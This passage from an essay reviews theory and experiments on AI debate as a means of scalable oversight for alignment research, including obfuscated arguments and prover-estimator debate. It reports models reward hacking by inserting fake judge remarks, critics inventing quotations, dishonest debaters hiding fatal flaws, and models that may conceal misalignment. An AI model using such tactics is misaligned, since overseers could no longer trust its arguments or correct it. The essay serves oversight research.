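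They also leave to future work any new or rare failures that nobody has a benchmark for. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, explains why such failures matter. According to the essay, developers have been able to fix most of the misalignment seen so far because they could easily recognise it. More capable models may hide it better. The August study tested agents on the kind of problem that the essay describes as manageable, though in a further experiment Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model.

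Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which nine Claude agents closed most of a performance gap, is closer to Carlsmith's second step. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones. The weak model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI, so the agents were improving a method of supervision, as Carlsmith hopes AI will. The gap is the difference between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. The experimenters needed correct answers to calculate how much of the gap the agents had closed, and nobody has those for conceptual alignment research.

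### Deciding what to measure

*Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

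He also counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research. In practice this work is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part, but he thinks AI could easily automate the rest of empirical research without automating this part. This happened in the August study, where people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues themselves describe dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks and agents look for promising methods.

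One additional experiment shows why the choice of benchmark matters. Two agents were allowed to submit only methods that another model judged novel. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, however, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy did worse. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores wouldn't have known that the novel sycophancy method was worse.

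This complicates the second step. Carlsmith counts inventing new tests of scalable oversight as empirical research, because people can run the tests once somebody has thought of them. Under Cotton-Barratt's classification, deciding what such a test should measure is conceptual research. A test can show that debate helps people find planted errors in philosophy papers without showing that those people would also notice what is wrong with a safety case. AIs that have only learned to do empirical research can't be trusted to choose the tests for conceptual research, so people would have to do much of the choosing themselves.

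Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because it takes much the same abilities as automating capability research. He would give more priority to working out what the AIs doing this research should measure. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports automated alignment research but similarly argues that people who don't work on the hard problems themselves won't know what they are automating and can't tell the AI how well it is doing.

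### Concepts in ordinary science

Another objection to Carlsmith's plan is that normal science already depends on conceptual thinking. A commenter gave an example from his reading about how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Some sources said about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. In his view, the shorter time measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two nerve cells, and researchers had wrongly assumed that it leaves mainly by reabsorption. Someone has to notice that assumption to correct it. He expected that some alignment experiments also measure something other than what their authors think.

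Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that his classification concerns how people judge an idea, not how they arrive at it. If an AI suggested that the chemical was drifting away instead of being reabsorbed, scientists could probably test this. Companies will also want AIs that are good at conceptual thinking, because they need it for other sciences.

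The commenter answered that people can check an idea only if the AI mentions it. He can't confirm an AI's claim that a paper isn't missing any important concept, and he had seen language models praise an explanation without pointing out a basic confusion in it.

Carlsmith thought this problem was about as serious in capability research, as long as the AI wasn't deliberately withholding ideas. A developer who asks for a better language model design can't be sure the AI has suggested the best one either. The commenter largely accepted this comparison, but said it was still unclear which methods would make AIs good at such thinking.

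The comparison is fair when the AI's task is to come up with ideas, since missing a better design only leaves the company with a less efficient model. It doesn't hold for a safety assessment, because a single overlooked problem can make the assessment wrong.

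## Whether the mathematical case for debate carries over to open-ended research claims

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, a judge who hears two opposed debaters can settle much harder questions than one who hears a single adviser. The theorem applies to precise mathematical questions, and its judge is a computer program that never makes a mistake. Applying it to a claim such as "this agenda will still work on systems smarter than us" takes further assumptions.

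### What the theorem says

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length n of the question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, "quickly" means in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential amount of time, such as 2ⁿ steps. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains much harder problems. (Wentworth's halting problem lies outside PSPACE, so the theorem doesn't cover it.)

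The judge in the theorem is a program that runs in polynomial time. If one adviser gives the judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle any question in NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE.

The difference comes from claims that contain "for every". Here is a small example, in which each variable is either true or false:

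there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z. She opens with x = true, which satisfies the first condition whatever Bob does. If Bob chooses y = false, she answers z = true, and the judge puts in the values and finds that both conditions hold. If she had opened with x = false, Bob would have won with y = false. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, the formula would be false, because Bob could always make y equal to z.

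An adviser working alone would have to show the judge that she has an answer to every possible y. This example has only two, but a formula with 50 "for every" choices has 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. In a debate, Bob picks one value each time, and the judge checks a single line of play. If Alice's claim is false, a perfect Bob will find a line on which she fails, so her success on the line they play is evidence that she could also win the others.

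Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could settle how many prime numbers there are in a huge range. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half, for example 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob points out that the count for the upper half is wrong, and Alice has to split that half too. After about ten splits they reach a single number that Alice calls prime and Bob doesn't. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test that one number. For numbers with 100 digits, about 332 splits would be enough, although nobody could list all the primes.

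A single adviser can do better if the judge may question her. Adi Shamir proved that a judge who asks one untrusted adviser random follow-up questions can also settle any problem in PSPACE. But this needs a mathematically exact rule for what counts as correct. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's result fails when the answer depends on a black box, which people can consult but whose workings they can't write down. Human judgement is such a black box. The debate theorem still holds in that case, which is a good reason to have a second debater when people are the judges.

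### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. The question has a definite answer.
2. The debaters can split a claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The judge checks the last step correctly.
4. Both debaters find the best available move at every turn.

Counting primes meets all of these conditions if the debaters have enough computing power, but each is hard to meet for the claim that a research agenda will still work on systems smarter than us.

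The question of whether a lie-detecting probe will "work" on "smarter" models has no definite answer until somebody defines those two words. The debaters could instead argue about a more precise claim, for example that the probe will catch at least 90% of the lies told by a model that programs better than any human. That claim is true or false, but nobody can find out which before the model exists. Somebody also has to decide whether missing up to 10% of lies is acceptable, which isn't a question of fact.

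Splitting the claim is harder than splitting a range of numbers, where anyone can see that the two halves cover the whole. An advocate of the probe might list 20 ways a smarter model could differ from today's and argue that none of them would break the probe. For example, the model might learn to hide its deception or represent it in a form the probe can't read. Nobody can show that the list is complete, and the critic can add a missing item only if it thinks of one.

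The judge then has to be right about the last step. The invented debate about probes ended with the debaters disagreeing about how far results from models that didn't know about a probe apply to a model that does. The judge in the theorem would return the correct answer, but a person can only give an opinion. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. A truthful debater may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges, but this wouldn't help if the judges share the bias.

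Finally, the best objection to an agenda may depend on something nobody has observed yet, and two copies of a model may both miss it. Irving and colleagues accepted that no practical system plays perfectly. They hoped that nearly perfect debaters would stay honest and only overlook some arguments, but admitted they had no solid argument for this.

A judge who doesn't trust the critic to find the best objection can refuse to count the lack of one as evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that judges could, in the worst case, decide only when one side has positively proved its point, but acknowledges that this gives up some of debate's theoretical power. The loss is serious for claims that contain "for every", because Alice's win in the formula above supports the claim only if Bob would have found a better y if one existed.

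Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". They used the results to argue that human supervision need not limit how capable a safely trained AI can be, and left the question of whether debate works with real people and models to experiments.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of perfect play caused problems as soon as people tried debate on hard questions. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

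Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. If she checks 100 different steps, she has a 10% chance, and to have a 95% chance she must check 950. If she began by thinking the argument was equally likely to have one false step or none, checking 100 steps without finding an error should lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

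A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, she looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts that claim, argues that it implies her answer, and defends both the claim and the implication in the same way. In a version they worked out in formal logic, each statement splits into two, and exactly one of the final statements is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and the debater can't tell which one is false.

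Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Computers can quickly tell that a number like this isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors, and gives the result of such a test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains an error but say she can't locate it.

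Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and checking the proof is easy. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the dishonest ones looked much like the honest ones. An honest argument could easily have 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim might be whether it was certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Few people can reliably make such fine distinctions.

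Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, people can trust debate only for problems in a class called MA, which is much like NP except that the judge may also use random checks. So most of debate's theoretical advantage over a single adviser disappears when the debaters can't search through everything. Debate can still help a judge with an argument too long for her to read, provided the debaters can find its flaws.

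### Leike's reply

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike said that people could supervise the primality task because an AI can explain why the test for primes works. The harder case is an AI that has a reliable intuition that a number is prime but can't give evidence for it. If the AI then writes code that relies on this intuition, an assistant can point out the missing evidence, and people should throw the code out even if they don't know whether the AI was honest.

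This is Leike's usual rule for work that people can't judge, and he accepted that it wastes some correct results. In this case he thought the loss could be substantial, because people might have to use slower code or do the task themselves.

Leike also thought that if the problem were common, researchers should be able to measure it by comparing how well a model recognises a flawed answer with how well it can point out the flaw. The gap his team found was surprisingly small, which suggests that the models could explain most of the flaws they recognised. But the gap didn't shrink as the models got larger, which Leike found worrying. The result also came from 2022 models on fairly easy tasks, so it is weak evidence about research at or beyond the level of human experts.

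His rule works when the evidence is plainly missing. But someone who makes an obfuscated argument does provide evidence, in the form of 1,000 plausible steps. To be safe, the judge would have to reject every argument long enough to hide a flaw and fragile enough for one flaw to ruin it. Many honest arguments are like that, so the harm the rule does depends on how much good alignment research relies on such arguments.

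### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the first repair, doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to win under the 2018 theorem, but needs only a polynomial amount in the new version, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge is efficient too, because she answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

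Their example is an AI that drafts a long legal contract. Lawyers could check every passage, but this would cost too much if the developer needed a verdict on thousands of drafts. Instead, one debater writes the contract along with a complete argument for why it is correct, in steps that a person could check. The other debater, the critic, looks for a step it thinks a person would reject, and the human judges only that step. If an argument has 1,000 written steps and one is false, the critic can examine all of them, because each is simple enough for it to predict the human's verdict. The argument therefore can't contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

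The protocol also works when human answers vary at random. But it doesn't correct people's systematic mistakes, since the proof treats human judgement as the standard of correctness.

The main limitation is that the AI must be able to write out its complete argument in enough detail that people could check it given enough time. An AI might know something through a short calculation in its own terms, but a version that people could follow might be far too long to write. Barnes and Christiano had noticed the same difficulty with human experts, who are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

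For a research claim, the standard is higher still. The AI must be able to write a case for an agenda, even a very long one, and careful people with unlimited time to read it must reach the right verdict. Doubly-efficient debate only helps people reach that same verdict with less work, so it can't settle how a smarter system will behave if those careful readers would still disagree.

### Prover-estimator debate

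Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid obfuscated arguments without making anyone write out the whole case. Their two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of these claims is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
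4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of an error, and a larger error earns more.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover presents 1,000 claims at once and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator says that each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true and that the conclusion is false. To earn much, the prover would have to pick out the one false claim, because every other estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. It can't do that, so the obfuscated argument earns it almost nothing.

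The same strategy can defeat an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 claims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true and says that the conclusion is false. The honest prover can't show a large error in any single estimate. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be connected in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change its conclusion is never more than ρ × ε, so a low ρ means a robust argument. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 claims to be true, ρ is 1,000. If an argument claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before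 the majority changed. In that case ρ is about 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

The protocol has two guarantees. An honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit its average reward without needing much more computing power than the prover. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Developers could also see from the prover's average reward whether training had worked.

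The guarantees hold on average over many questions. They give developers reason to expect that training will reward correct answers, but they don't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate, which is what a laboratory needs when it chooses a research agenda. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.

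Stability also affects how many debates developers need. If each claim splits into ten and the debate has three rounds, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. If one false claim is enough to ruin the argument, ρ is 10, and developers need on the order of 10³ = 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. They could check every claim for the same effort. If ρ is 4, they need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates. The debaters must also keep the number of claims per round small, because the proof's bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims.

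The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the corrected version of July 2026. This is a small example of experts missing a flaw in their own argument. Others could confirm the flaw once it was found, because the argument was a mathematical proof.

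### Checking a robust argument without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether a second debater is always necessary. They object that debate assumes two equally able AIs, at least one of which is truthful. They design methods for a single untrusted adviser that work when human judgement is a black box. One group of methods requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

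The judge can then rely on random checks. Suppose a conclusion changes only if more than 1% of the answers behind it are wrong. An adviser defending a false conclusion then has to give false answers to more than 1% of the questions. If the judge checks 300 at random, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. The actual methods are more complicated because the judge must also make sure the adviser doesn't change its answers or the questions during the process.

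Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right isn't worth much. They suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This helps with random mistakes, but people who share a misunderstanding will give the same wrong answer to every version. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method can make all computations robust, because some results depend on every answer.

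Both this robustness and the stability that the prover needs exclude conclusions that one hidden mistake could reverse, though the two aren't mathematically identical. Li and colleagues' 2026 rules, under which a debater loses for relying on a narrow majority, have the same aim. All three approaches therefore impose much the same restriction. They make a good case for using AI to summarise large bodies of evidence, such as hundreds of experiments on a training method. They make a weaker case for using it in conceptual alignment research, where a whole argument often depends on one or two assumptions.

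### Analogies, forecasts and judgements of importance

The definition of stability can be applied to a debate about whether any of the 20 ways in which a smarter model might break the probe would do so. If one would, the critic's argument has ρ = 1, because its conclusion changes only if that one claim is wrong. If none would, the advocate has to be right about all 20, so ρ = 20. An estimator could give each a 5% chance of breaking the probe, which comes to a 64% chance that at least one does if they are independent. The advocate can't show that any single estimate is off by more than five percentage points.

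The theory therefore supports using debate to find a fatal problem with an agenda more than using it to show that there is none. A laboratory that followed prover-estimator debate strictly would reject many agendas that would have worked. Such strictness is a reasonable way to avoid a dangerous mistake, but it doesn't help the laboratory choose between agendas that all depend on many things not going wrong. Even when debate is used to find problems, the judge must be able to tell whether an alleged problem is real.

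Arguments by analogy make this difficult. The judge can check the facts behind an analogy, such as whether the earlier models knew about the probe, but she also has to decide how much the resemblance matters. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed for, and knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. An experienced researcher may rightly feel that an approach will fail because it resembles others that did, but be unable to break this feeling down into steps. UK AISI lists this difficulty as a possible weakness of its safety case, since a model might have learned useful rules of thumb that it can't easily turn into deductive arguments.

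Forecasts add another problem, which Irving and colleagues noticed in debates about simulations with random events. A debater can choose a sequence of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. If an advocate predicts ten developments in a row and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance. A critic who has to name one bad step will have trouble, but could offer an equally plausible story with a different ending. That would show the judge that such stories can't settle the question, but Irving and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest critic could use the same method against a good forecast.

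The debaters can state probabilities instead, but Barnes and Christiano show why the judge then needs to score them carefully. Suppose something has a 98% chance of happening, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A better scoring rule penalises the overconfident debater heavily in the other 2% of cases, so the honest debater scores better on average. But a debate about a system that doesn't exist has no outcome to score against, so the debaters can only learn to match the judge's own forecast or to change it.

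The theorem applies least to claims about importance. Whether a laboratory should work on deception before some other danger depends partly on facts that debaters can argue about, such as how likely each danger is. It also depends on how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm. Until somebody sets that weight, the question has no correct answer for a computation to produce, however long it runs.

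Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant questions divide into two groups. Some would depend on every step being exactly right, as mathematical proofs do, and debaters could write those arguments in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Others would depend on a lot of noisy evidence, as much of science does, and prover-estimator debate could handle them. Many conceptual claims about alignment fit neither group. They are too vague for Lean, and the evidence for them is scarce, often comes from the same few models, and may all fail for the same reason.

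The theorem still gives us a reason to use debate on the parts of these claims that lead to something a person can check, and a single such check may be enough to reject a bad agenda. For the other parts, the verdict is only as good as the judge's opinion on the last question the debaters leave her. Irving and colleagues argued that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. We need experiments to find out whether people reach that level.

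## What experiments on debate have found, and on which kinds of question

To test debate, experimenters need a question whose answer they know and a judge who doesn't know it. They give the debaters an advantage over the judge, such as by letting only the debaters read a text, using a weaker model as the judge, or giving only the debaters a tool like a calculator. Two AIs argue for different answers, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks the right one. They compare this with how often the judge is right alone, or after hearing a single adviser, a setup called consultancy.

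If a question has no known answer, experimenters can't tell whether a debate made the judge more accurate or only changed her mind. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions that have no correct answer, so the experimenters could compare how persuasive the debaters were but couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy. Training a judge also requires known answers. In the debate research Anthropic (2023) described, judges practised on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

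When a laboratory has to choose between alignment agendas, nobody yet knows which choice is right. Experimenters can therefore test debate only on other questions, most of which they chose because somebody could check the answers.

### What counts as success

In the usual form of consultancy, the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that this is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who often hears only the wrong side.

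If the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, a judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. When Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose, it argued for the correct answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would be right just as often, but she would also believe an adviser that lied.

They therefore measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after an AI has argued for it, and gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 after the same AI has argued for that. The score is

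ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

A positive score means that telling the truth is the better strategy. A judge who believes everything scores zero, since ln 1 − ln 1 = 0.

Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than giving the judge no help. Adding rounds made no significant difference. The experiment was small. The AIs also lied only because the experimenters told them to, and an AI with its own reasons for lying might lie better.

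### Questions about a hidden text

Most early experiments used reading comprehension questions. The debaters read a short story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested longer debates between skilled human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. Debate had no such advantage when the debaters were GPT-4 instead of people.

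In 2024, Khan and colleagues successfully used debate between language models on the same kind of question. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself. Michael reports that debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. This experiment used a judge with better-calibrated confidence because the judge in an earlier study had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

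Some of these gains came from giving the judge information she lacked. A debater can help her by quoting the decisive sentence, even if she gets no better at weighing arguments. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. In many of these, the judge was a weaker model than the debaters but could see everything they saw. Debate still tended to beat a single adviser, though by less, and it didn't consistently beat the judge working alone.

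This second kind of gap is closer to the one in conceptual alignment research. The judge can usually read the same papers as the debaters, but she may not be able to tell which argument in them is right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution.

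The experiment tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. For one of the three pairs that improved, the gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge got simpler instructions.

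Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is the kind of improvement alignment research needs most. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones that it rejected hardly changed.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem about trees, which are branching diagrams made of points. The program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes added up to a given number s. The proposer's program gave up only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. A judge without a critic ran through the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic gave the example n = 3 and s = 3, the judge worked out for itself that this case is impossible, because the smallest sum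 is 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, a program worked for every whole number except zero. The critic said so, but the judge didn't check the objection and confidently rejected it, citing a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the pair this judge came from. The judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31% when there was one.

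For debate to help, the critic also had to be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, which is the advantage Leike's plan relies on, but this didn't predict where debate would help. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

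The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. When the experimenters removed the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. This is good evidence for getting a second opinion, but weaker evidence for the theory of debate, which depends on a longer exchange. The critic could also agree with the proposer, so the two weren't always opponents.

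In trial debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so finding a flaw in the reasoning didn't show that the answer was wrong. Similarly, refuting the argument for a research agenda doesn't show that the agenda would fail, as in the debate about probes.

### Debate as a way of training

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is a harder test of debate than having the judge assess finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They knew the correct answers but trained the model only on a weaker model's verdicts.

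When the model had no critic to face, it learned to add remarks that pretended to come from the judge. It was doing this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training it together with a critic largely prevented this:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
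| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The absolute gain was only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge. But a word limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

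Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first debater reply made up for much of this. Training with the weakened judge and a reply brought the model to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

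Replies may have helped here but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiment because the critics made different kinds of mistakes. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win and mostly erred by accepting bad solutions, so replies had few false objections to correct. If this explanation is right, one critique may be enough to judge a finished piece of work, but a developer who trains critics to win will also need someone to answer them.

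Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with fewer resources by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. It tested this on 28 questions involving code, formal proofs and puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Allowing a reply to the critique improved accuracy on code and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. By contrast, in early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't train alongside its opponent didn't help. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its selection may have been too weak for a better critic to matter, which could explain the difference.

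### Debate with weak-to-strong training

Debate can also help with weak-to-strong training, the subject of Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, by improving the weaker model's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), two copies of a strong model debate each question, and four weaker models learn to answer it using the transcript. The strong model then learns from the average of their answers.

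Weak-to-strong training with debate raised the strong model's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points over ordinary weak-to-strong training on the four tasks in the study. On science questions, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.6%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on correct answers. Some of the gain came from averaging four weaker models instead of using one.

The fourth task was about which chatbot replies people prefer, so it was the closest to a matter of judgement. Accuracy there rose from 49.5% to 50.2%. The weak model alone had scored 48.8%, and a strong model trained on people's actual preferences scored 50.8%, so debate recovered

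(50.2 − 48.8) / (50.8 − 48.8) = 70%

of the gap. But guessing would score 50%, so all four figures are close to chance. They provide almost no evidence about whether debate helps with matters of judgement.

### Disputed and unfamiliar facts

Two studies with human judges more closely resemble a research dispute, because many of the judges began with a wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against published research. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using relevant sources, and the judge could ask questions.

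Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The sceptics improved as much through debate as the other judges, from 62.0% to 69.0%. But they also improved with a single adviser, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used little-known facts about science and technology. In one example, somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed has to judge a claim about American policy towards them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and didn't rise after they questioned a single adviser. This is a large improvement, but accuracy started below the 50% that guessing would give and ended not far above it.

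Of the judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident. Combining several judges' votes, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy.

AI judges had mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These failures matter even though people did better, because AI judges would have to give most of the verdicts in training.

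In both studies, the debaters could draw on facts that experts had already established, and the judges' task was to learn what those experts knew. But experts disagree on the main conceptual questions in alignment.

### Two persuaders and one judge

A judge who listens to two AIs may simply follow the better speaker, and recent evidence suggests that AIs are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

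The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts did as well as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

Debate might neutralise this skill by giving it to both sides. Suppose the judge's leaning towards the true answer is

L = B + (T − F) + V.

B is how far the judge leaned towards the true answer before the debate. T is the persuasive skill of the debater arguing for the true answer, and F is that of the debater arguing for the false one. V is the effect of evidence the judge can check for herself. If the debaters are copies of one model, T and F should be about equal and cancel out, which leaves B + V.

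Rahman and colleagues' results support this. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. The effect of a second speaker is clearest among judges who accepted the scientific consensus. With a single adviser, those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one 36% of the time, although the adviser argued for the wrong answer in only about half of these sessions. They switched only 13% of the time in debates, where one speaker always argued for the wrong answer.

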